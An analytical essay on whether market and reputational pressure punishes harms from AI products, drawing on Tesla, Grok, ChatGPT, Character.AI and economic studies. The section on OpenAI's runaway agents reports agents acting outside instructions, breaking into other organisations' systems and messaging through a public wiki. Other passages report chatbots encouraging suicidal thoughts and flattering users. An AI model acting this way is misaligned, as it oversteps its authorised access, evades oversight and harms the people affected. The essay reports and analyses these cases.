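On the day of the Benavides verdict, the analyst Dan Ives said it would "send shockwaves" through the industry, as quoted in Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla's shares closed 1.8% lower. The market fell 1.6% after bad news about American jobs, and Tesla's shares usually move by more than the market, so their return after adjusting for the market was close to zero and may have been positive. By the end of the year, the shares had risen by more than 40%. A large fall would have been odd, since $243 million was about 0.025% of Tesla's value. Investors could have read the verdict as a sign of many more to come, but Electrek puts the lawsuits against Tesla at up to $14.5 billion, which is still less than 2% of the company's value.

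Tesla's sales fell from 1.81 million cars in 2023 to 1.79 million in 2024 and 1.64 million in 2025. Nothing ties this decline to Autopilot crashes in particular. Chinese carmakers were taking customers, the US government ended its tax credit for electric cars, and many buyers objected to the politics of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. People had known about Autopilot deaths since 2016, and sales still grew more than twentyfold between then and 2023.

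Unlike Cruise, Tesla and Waymo can afford to wait. Tesla's investors value it largely for what they hope its self-driving technology will earn, and Waymo has Alphabet's financial backing.

Waymo's failures are easy to see. Anyone can recognise its cars, and cameras on the Austin buses filmed the violations. Waymo also publishes its crash rates and the mileage used to calculate them, though federal rules require companies to report only the crashes. Tesla discloses much less. A bystander who sees a Tesla run a stop sign cannot tell whether Autopilot or the owner was driving, and the company holds most of the evidence. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

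How strongly even a very large award deters Tesla depends on how often it expects to lose similar cases. The jury put the harm at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, so Tesla's expected payout for such a crash covers the harm only if it expects to lose more than 53% of similar cases (129 divided by 243). If the appeal court cuts the award to $172 million, the threshold rises to 75%. If crash data stay hidden in most cases, so that Tesla expects to lose only one in ten, its expected payout with the full award is about $24 million, less than a fifth of the harm.

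## Do users leave chatbot companies after a scandal?

Someone who no longer trusts a chatbot can delete the app in seconds and install a rival's for free, while a driver who no longer trusts Tesla has to sell a car. So if any AI company's customers leave after a scandal, chatbot users should be the first.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to alter photos. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. Many were responses to users who asked it to undress real women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8 million of the images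 were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images. It estimated that more than 23,000 of those showed children, based on finding 101 in a sample of 20,000 images.

Grok's US market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January during a backlash over sexualized images, according to Apptopia figures in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Its share had already been growing for a year, but by an average of about 1.1 percentage points a month, so the 3.8-point gain was unusually large.

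Apptopia's own February brief gives lower figures for Grok's share in the same two months, 12% and 15.2% (Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*). Reuters' figures are probably higher because they cover only ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok; the three shares add up to 100%. In Blacker's figures those three apps have 85.7% of the market, and 15.2 divided by 85.7 is 17.7%. By either measure, Grok's share grew by about 27% during the worst of the scandal.

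Some people may have come to Grok for the feature that caused the outrage, in which case the news coverage was free advertising. If the public wants a harmful feature, the company's own loss from the scandal (L in the earlier example) is below zero, so it has a reason to cause the harm. Other people may have wanted a chatbot for ordinary reasons, and either not known about the images or not cared. If the public is indifferent in this way, the company has no reason to prevent the harm.

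It's hard to tell the two apart from what happened when X restricted the feature, because the restrictions were only partial. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and about a week later it stopped everyone from using Grok's X account to put real people in bikinis and similar clothing. But as Conger and colleagues point out, these limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Apptopia's market shares measure use of the app, so X's restrictions may even have raised Grok's figures by sending people to it. In February, Reuters found the chatbot still making such images, and an xAI executive boasted to staff of generating six billion images in 30 days.

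The decline came later, with downloads of Grok falling from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, after xAI had added restrictions and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. The blocks can't explain the decline in the United States, where daily use fell by 28.2% between April and June. After rising in February, daily use there did not rise again until August, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) for September. Apptopia infers in *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) for July that the people leaving were mostly casual users.

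Americans' daily use of Grok began to fall in March, not in January, when the images were all over the news. That timing looks more like people losing interest than punishing xAI, perhaps because the images had become harder to make or the novelty had worn off. Rivals were also improving. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, suspects that promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's rise, which would have little to do with the images. Demand for the feature probably explains some of the jump in January, but nobody has measured how much.

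The pressure on xAI to change came mostly from governments. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had all begun investigations by the time Conger and colleagues published their estimate. Even then, the company's response was incomplete:

- In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.
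- In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.
- In the same month xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images. This puts the blame on the user, while other lawsuits put it on xAI (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).
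- In October the British regulator Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok but had still not decided whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, while the European Commission's investigation of X was still open. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, also notes that X never mentioned Grok in the three annual risk reports it had sent to the EU. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, and Grok had more than 80 million monthly users by the end of the year. Such a small team suggests that the company was not very afraid of a scandal.

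### The Pentagon boycott

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon because it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement in which the Pentagon accepted limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Many ChatGPT users were furious anyway, and calls to cancel and delete the app spread on Reddit and Instagram.

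The next day, US deletions of ChatGPT rose by 295% and one-star reviews by 775%, according to Sensor Tower data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. The backlash outlasted the first weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), also from Sensor Tower, reports that deletions peaked in the week of 9 March at about 200% above their usual level.

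Users left ChatGPT because they objected to OpenAI's choice of customer, not because the product had failed. Their departure shows that users can leave quickly, but not whether they would leave over an accident.

The number of users who left is harder to estimate, because Lee gives only percentages. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes the app each day, quadrupling that rate would raise it to only one in 500. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday after the announcement, but many people use chatbots less at weekends, and the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1% of them had switched to Claude, its user numbers would have grown by about 60%, so a boycott can greatly benefit a smaller rival without doing much damage to its target.

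Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI added wording to the agreement against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Critics, including users, seem to have won this change without help from a court or regulator.

ChatGPT lost share in the following weeks, but the monthly figures don't show that the boycott sped up its decline. Its share of daily US app users fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for May. ChatGPT had already fallen from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February, or 2.5 percentage points a month, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for March. From February to April it lost about 2 points a month.

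The bigger change was in which competitors gained share. Up to February, most of the share ChatGPT lost went to Gemini, which Google promotes through Android and its search engine. After that, Gemini's share stayed at about 25% while Claude's rose. The boycott may therefore have affected which chatbot people switched to more than whether they left ChatGPT.

Even Claude's rise has other explanations. Apptopia attributes it largely to a better product and to advertising for the app, and notes that Claude had been gaining since late January. According to Huang's figures, Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults which chatbots they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% in the first days of March, 4.4% in the middle of the month and 4.3% in early April.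 The first survey took place after OpenAI's agreement, so the results can't be compared with usage before it, and Epoch AI declines to attribute the rise to any single event.

Claude kept much of its gain in users. Its share of daily US users reached 16.6% in July and fell to 14.4% in August, although by then its downloads were 57% below their March high.

ChatGPT passed a billion monthly app users in May, according to Sensor Tower estimates that Reuters (2026) reported. Its share could fall while its user numbers rose because the market was growing. The billion also counts people worldwide who opened the app at least once in a month, whereas Apptopia's share counts Americans on an average day.

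Claude's user count depends even more on the measure. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion Users Faster Than Any App in History* and The American Bazaar both cite Sensor Tower, but one gives Claude 56 million monthly users and the other 245 million, apparently because the larger number includes website users.

| Measure, spring 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US users of the main chatbot apps (Apptopia, April) | 38.1% | 13.1% |
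| Monthly users worldwide, app only (Sensor Tower) | 1 billion | 56 million |
| Monthly users worldwide, wider count (Sensor Tower) | 1.1 billion | 245 million |

ChatGPT is about 18 times Claude's size counting apps alone, but less than five times its size on the wider count. Many people probably use Claude on a computer at work, and a study of app deletions would miss them. Apptopia's market-share figures can also jump for reasons unrelated to users. In July it added Meta AI to its US comparison, which lowered every other chatbot's share, so Grok's 8.7% in June isn't comparable with its 15.2% in January.

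### Deaths linked to chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on the companion app Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed its technology. The following May a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, before a jury had decided who was responsible.

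The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over deaths. None of the eight had reached trial by the start of 2026. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Adams was a third party, since the conversations with ChatGPT were her son's.

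Both companies announced safety changes soon after families sued them. Character.AI promised new protections when Garcia sued, including a message directing users to a suicide helpline. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, days after a second suit. But it let under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters until 25 November 2025, 21 months after Sewell died. By the time it announced that ban, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and several other companies, and two US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued and launched them at the end of September 2025.

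The order of events suggests that lawsuits and the prospect of regulation forced these changes. News coverage helped, but most of it was about the lawsuits. Without Garcia's complaint, few people outside her family would have known what her son and the chatbot had written to each other.

One piece of evidence is consistent with users leaving. ChatGPT's number of daily users stopped growing in early September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued, according to Apptopia. In July, people aged 17 to 25 spent more time per day in the app than any other age group, but by October they spent the least.

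That timing is suggestive, but Google had released a very popular image editor for Gemini in late August, and Gemini's US share roughly doubled over the next six months. OpenAI had also just replaced ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's own count of weekly users kept rising, from 800 million in October to 900 million in February. The daily and weekly counts could both be right, because daily use can stay flat while weekly use grows if new users open the app less often than old ones. Neither count shows signs of a mass departure over the deaths.

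The clearest reaction from customers was in support of a model later involved in a scandal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to its warm manner protested so loudly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Adam Raine had been using GPT-4o, and in a lawsuit filed later that month, his parents called its eagerness to please a defect. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when, by the company's count, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day.

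A companion app's most dangerous quality may therefore be the one its customers like most. Character.AI also openly gave up users for safety when it banned under-18s, who by its own estimate made up less than a tenth of its users. Klein and Leffler's model assumes that customers stop buying when they discover poor quality, so it doesn't account for customers who like the defect.

Most users also have little reason to fear for themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Out of 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse. The other 99.85% could read about Adam Raine, feel terrible for his parents and still see no reason to stop using ChatGPT themselves.

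### OpenAI's runaway agents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside their instructions. Many happened during training or testing, and in some the agents got into other organisations' computer systems.

OpenAI was often not the first to report these incidents. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks beforehand, as the company's later technical report revealed. In September outsiders were again the first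 to report a case, in which agents had used a German wiki as a message board.

The delays were longest where nobody outside noticed anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from government emails:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent gets into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieves some non-public data |
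| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government, and for the last 29 its staff had a record of what had happened. The government was responsible for the next nine days of delay. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained about how long disclosure had taken (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

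By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, though a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in.

OpenAI changed a good deal in response. In July it announced that it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach (OpenAI, 2026). It cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. After another failure to contain a model, it paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). TechSpot puts the computing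 cost of reviewing old records at more than $500,000 a day. This is a serious amount of work, but the computing cost is less than 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year.

OpenAI also adopted a framework for reporting such incidents, a week and a half after the press covered the German wiki. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep a case to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Publicity seems to have worked here, and it came from a victim, some researchers and some journalists. Australia's government has since set up a taskforce and is considering an AI safety law for 2027.

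Any customer reaction is hard to see in OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that sales grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. The third quarter included the Hugging Face breach and the news about Medicare. Growth then stopped, and at the end of November revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations.

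The people who described that plateau to the Wall Street Journal blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds strong competition from Google and Anthropic. None of this reporting names the incidents disclosed in October as a cause. The revenue figure is also rough, because companies have no standard way of turning a month's sales into annualised revenue and OpenAI won't explain its method. It could easily hide an effect of a few per cent, but nobody has shown one.

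OpenAI's customers had little at stake in the Medicare case, and cancelling ChatGPT in protest would not have made them safer. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, and the data belonged to a foreign government.

### Why most users stay

Leaving a chatbot is free, but heavy users rarely do it. In Apptopia's May brief, which tracks Americans from month to month, about 68% of the heaviest users of AI apps are still heavy users a month later, and almost none stop completely. Half of the lightest users drop out in any given month, and about a quarter of all lapsed users return the next month. With this much turnover, many of the people who delete an app after a scandal would have deleted it soon anyway.

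Users who try a rival chatbot don't necessarily switch to it. In the three months to June, 86% of American users regularly used only one chatbot app, with regular use defined as opening it at least five times in a month. Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. Sensor Tower found a drop of only 5% when it compared a later month with the previous eight. In all three other combinations of old and new apps that Apptopia looked at, users spent more time with the old app after downloading the new one.

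Users may stay partly because a chatbot stores what they have told it, and if they switch, they have to teach the new one their job, their writing style and their children's names again. Anthropic released a tool for importing these memories into Claude around the time of the boycott, and Lee thinks it may have helped people move. Rules requiring every company to let users take their data with them would make it easier to punish a company by leaving, although users would still have to want to leave.

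The users who leave most readily are the free ones, who bring in the least revenue. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 5 million pay $20 a month. After a scandal, 2% of the free users and 0.2% of the paying ones delete it. Newspapers will report an exodus of nearly two million people, but only 10,000 of them were paying. The company loses $200,000 of its $100 million in monthly subscription revenue. Advertising will change this calculation because it makes free users a source of revenue too. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

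The number of people a scandal harmed does not explain how many users left. Grok's images harmed far more people than any of the other scandals, yet Grok gained users while it was producing the images. The fastest loss came when ChatGPT users left over an agreement that had not yet hurt anyone. Those users were acting on principle, which gives some hope that customers will defend strangers. But their choice was unusually easy, because the makers of two similar products had just publicly taken opposite sides. Someone upset about Adam Raine's death had no such alternative, because it was far from obvious that any other chatbot was safer for a teenager.

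Like pedestrians hit by a robotaxi, the women in Grok's pictures often weren't customers, so they had no xAI account to close. Many of the people most appalled by the pictures had probably never opened the app either. In January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies left them there.

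## Which kinds of harm do markets fail to punish?

Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, surveyed decades of economic research in 2012 and concluded that companies often suffer a large reputational penalty for harming people they trade with, such as customers, investors and suppliers, but little or none for harming third parties, who have no dealings with them.

### Fraud and pollution

Two of Karpoff's own studies, both based on share prices, show the contrast.

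Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average the companies lost 38% of their market value. Some of that only undid the lie, because the false accounts had pushed the share price up. The whole loss divides as follows:

- 24.5% was the correction to what the company had really been worth;
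- 8.8% was the expected cost of fines and lawsuits;
- 66.6% was lost reputation.

Lost reputation therefore cost these companies roughly a quarter of their value, more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. Investors expected customers, suppliers and lenders to want better terms from a company that had lied. Companies that depended more on unwritten promises lost more, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

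*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. An article of the same name by the investment firm Mirova gives the details. Across 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, a company's share price fell by 1.69% on average when an allegation was first reported. In cases with known penalties, the legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while the shares fell by only 0.62%. Excluding cases that first became news when the company settled, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the cost of the clean-up and the type of harm made no difference.

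Pollution doesn't make a company's product worse, so its customers have no reason to pay less. Victims such as the fishermen in Polinsky and Shavell's example don't buy from the company, so they can't punish it by buying less. False financial accounts are different because they deceive investors and lenders, whose money the company will need again.

Lying about profits also makes investors doubt a company's other figures, though, which a leaking pipe doesn't do. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) offers a fairer comparison, because both kinds of victim come from cases brought by British financial regulators between 2001 and 2011. The regulators announced each case only once, after settling the fine, and private lawsuits rarely followed, so the researchers didn't have to guess the legal costs. Reputational losses averaged nearly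 nine times the fines, but they occurred only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors. Share prices didn't react when the victims were third parties, such as people harmed by money laundering.

Other studies of pollution have found similar results. Jones and Rubin's *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* covers 73 events at American power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992 and finds no significant share-price reaction overall. Investors do not seem to have become more sensitive to pollution since then. Brady, Evans and Wehrly's *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (2019) repeats the analysis of pollution cases with newer data and finds that share prices fell by less than before and that the reputational penalty was again insignificant.

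The size of the penalty for harming customers is less certain. Armour and colleagues note that a large study of corporate lawsuits found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included less serious cases. They also found smaller losses at larger companies, which suggests that Alphabet or Microsoft would lose proportionally less than a start-up. The average penalty for harming third parties is close to zero, but there can be exceptions, such as the boycott of ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement.

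### When the airline is not at fault

Most people killed in airline crashes are customers, so other customers have reason to worry, but they learn little about an airline from a crash that was not its fault.

*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) sorted 56 airline crashes from 1964 to 1987 by cause. After the 34 crashes that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 2.3% over two days, or about $31 million in 1990 prices. After the other 22, in which the airline was not at fault, the estimated fall was about half as large and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame.

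That conclusion goes a little further than the data. A loss that can't be distinguished from zero may not be distinguishable from 2.3% either, and a test of the two groups together can't rule out that both kinds of crash caused the same loss. Part of the penalty also came from insurance rather than passengers. Airlines at fault paid higher premiums, worth about $10 million per crash, which account for between a third and a half of the loss.

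If investors do care about blame, a company gains by persuading them that someone else was responsible, as Tesla did for years by blaming the drivers of its cars.

### Harms that are hard to trace or slow to appear

Customers can't punish a company for a harm unless they know which company caused it. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to work better for transport than for social media. A teenager who becomes depressed may use four apps, sleep badly and have trouble at school, so it is hard to tell how much any one app contributed.

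However, markets don't always punish a failure even when the company responsible is known. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. Only 48 had a recorded public response, such as an acknowledgement from the company that made or used the system. Many incidents drew little or no formal response even though one large technology company had both built and deployed the system. Deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify prompted the greatest demand for new laws. These findings suggest that companies can often ignore failures that are publicly known to be theirs, but the evidence about markets is indirect, because the database depends on what journalists choose to cover and a company can lose customers without issuing a statement.

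Markets can fail to punish harm that appears slowly, as tobacco shows. Cigarettes have killed more of their own customers than almost any other product, but lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette. The British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence of the link in 1950, yet total cigarette sales in the United States didn't peak until 1981. Addiction explains part of that, but asbestos, which is not addictive, also sold for decades after doctors recognised its dangers, because the diseases it causes typically take 20 to 50 years to develop.

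Delay weakens the incentive to be safe, even if the company eventually pays in full. At an interest rate of 8% a year, a loss of $1 billion in 30 years is worth about $99 million today, and the managers who made the decision will probably have retired by then. AI companies replace their models far more often than tobacco companies change their cigarettes. By the time anyone has measured a slowly developing harm from a chatbot, the company may have withdrawn that version, and it can argue that the new one is different.

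### One victim or a million

People often respond more strongly to one victim they can picture than to many victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, gave volunteers $5 and a chance to donate some of it to a hunger charity. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations to $1.43.

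The result of this famous experiment may not be reliable. Lee and Feeley's 2016 review of 41 studies found only a very small average effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found no difference.

The evidence from newspapers is much more striking. The statistician Arnold Barnett counted front-page stories in the New York Times over a year from October 1988:

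| Cause of death | Front-page stories | Stories per 1,000 US deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial jets | 51 | 138.2 |
| AIDS | 35 | 2.3 |
| Homicide | 35 | 1.7 |
| Cars | 4 | 0.08 |
| Suicide | 1 | 0.03 |
| Cancer | 7 | 0.02 |

Plane crashes got about 1,700 times as much front-page coverage per death as car crashes. Public opinion was also out of line with the risk. Brookings' *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2016) cites a Gallup poll in which the car was the most common choice for the safest form of transport. Yet fewer than 14,000 people had died in American airline disasters up to 2000, and nearly three times as many die on the roads every year.

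Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports that people worry most about hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, and about hazards that are new and poorly understood. They treat an accident involving such a hazard as a warning of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it was extremely expensive for the industry. Many people see AI as both new and hard to control, so a minor AI accident could also cost the industry far more than its direct harm would suggest.

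Publicity doesn't always reduce sales for long, though. After a DC-10 airliner crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of their old level.

Harms spread over a whole society have no obvious victim for the press to feature. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies mention such harms to investors. Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must warn investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. If markets punish a kind of harm, the companies that might cause it ought to mention it in these reports. The study matched 1,901 AI incidents to the reports that the companies involved filed before and after. In half of the cases,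 the company never mentioned the kind of harm involved in the incident.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk less often when the harm was more widespread. They did not disclose it in 41% of incidents that hurt individuals or organisations, 53% of those that hurt groups and 78% of those that hurt society. They disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had warned investors about the kind of harm Gemini caused, but not about harm to the press.

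A company that didn't warn investors about a risk may still have lost money when the harm occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what they lost, and their sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Amazon had warned investors about the relevant risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents, some of which injured workers, perhaps because one injury hardly affects a company of its size. But a harm too small for Amazon's investors to notice also gives them no reason to press Amazon to prevent it.

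Companies have become much more open about most AI risks. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, that share has been 96% since the start of 2024.

### Does hiding a failure pay?

Fear of publicity can lead a company to disclose less instead of doing less harm, as it apparently did at Cruise. Investors' reaction to early recalls adds to the temptation to withhold information.

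The usual reply is that covering up a failure is riskier than admitting it, because people punish deceit more harshly than error. Karpoff and colleagues' fraud study supports this. For every dollar by which false accounts had inflated a company's value, the company lost that dollar when the fraud was exposed, plus another $3.08.

Even a penalty that large deters lying only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a company gains $1 from false accounts if nobody finds out, and ends up $3.08 worse off if somebody does. With a chance q of exposure, lying pays on average when

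(1 − q) × $1 > q × $3.08

which is true whenever q is below about 25%.

Nobody knows the value of q for accounting fraud. Karpoff and colleagues compared the number of companies that the authorities pursued with the number that corrected their published accounts. This gives a rate of 40%, or 80% if half the corrections were innocent, though they call these estimates very rough. Another comparison gives a far lower figure. The authorities pursued an average of 0.32% of listed companies a year, while Armour, Mayer and Polo's column for VoxEU cites an estimate that around 15% of companies commit fraud each year. That would put the chance of exposure at about 2% a year, or 8–9% for a fraud that lasts four years. The true chance may be higher, because the 15% estimate probably includes offences that the SEC would never pursue, but the plausible range still includes values at which lying is profitable.

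Yahoo is a well-documented case of a company hiding a failure of its product. Hackers stole data from hundreds of millions of its accounts in 2014. Its security staff knew within days, but Yahoo didn't tell the public for almost two years, by which time it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon. After Yahoo disclosed this breach and another, Verizon cut the price by $350 million, or about 7%. The SEC later fined Yahoo's successor $35 million for not disclosing the 2014 breach sooner. Exposure did hurt Yahoo, but it is impossible to tell how much of the price cut was for the secrecy rather than the stolen data.

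AI companies can probably hide failures more easily than other companies can hide false accounts. A company that falsifies its accounts has to deceive an outside auditor every year, but in most countries nobody outside a chatbot company regularly reads its records of dangerous conversations. The chatbot company can also choose not to search those records itself, so that it has no known failures to hide.

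Companies rarely volunteer information about AI failures to their investors. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, searched 9,821 annual reports by UK companies for harm that AI had already caused and found actual incidents in four of them. In Allmendinger and colleagues' American sample, the company itself reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Most of those incidents had already been in the news, so the companies were not keeping them secret, but investors who relied on companies to tell them about AI failures would know very little.

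### Which AI harms escape?

The table shows how these conditions apply to six harms from AI products. Entries marked with an asterisk are based on evidence about AI. The others are analogies with older products or inferences from how the product works.

| Harm | Who suffers | Can people trace it to one company? | Does it appear quickly? | Can outsiders discover it? | Likely penalty from the market |
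|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi injury | One passenger or bystander* | Yes* | Yes* | Usually* | Small from customers* |
| False answer | The user, or the business that runs the chatbot* | Yes* | Often | Yes, if somebody checks | Large if it is publicly embarrassing*, otherwise small |
| Emotional dependence | The user* | Rarely | No* | Only from private chats* | Small* |
| Privacy leak | Users and people they write about | Rarely | No | Only if the company or the thief reveals it | About 1% of the company's value |
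| Fraud or hacking with a model | Mostly strangers | Rarely* | Yes | They see the crime but seldom the model | Small* |
| Biased decision | Many applicants, who are not the AI company's customers | Sometimes | No | Only by comparing many decisions | Small |

False answers are the kind of harm that best fits the argument that bad publicity makes companies safer. In *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by chatbots and similar systems, reputational damage was the main harm to the organisation using the system in almost 90% of cases. About a fifth of those organisations suffered severely, and they often took the system offline. The 90% figure is high partly because failures that embarrass nobody rarely get reported. The severe cases also differ greatly in how much harm they did. The parcel company DPD withdrew a chatbot that had sworn at a customer, and an American eating-disorder charity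 withdrew one that had given dieting advice to people seeking help. The embarrassment fell on the organisations whose names were on the chatbots, and few people would have known who had built the underlying models.

In cases of fraud and hacking, it is usually unclear which company's AI was used. Someone who loses her savings to a caller with her son's cloned voice can't tell whose software cloned it. Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 3,828 involved malicious use, and in 1,706 of those they could not identify any organisation that had provided or deployed the system. When they could match fraud and scams to a company's reports, the company had left that risk out in 42% of cases. Companies were more likely to add a warning about fraud and scams later than they were for other harms, which Allmendinger and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing outside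 pressure.

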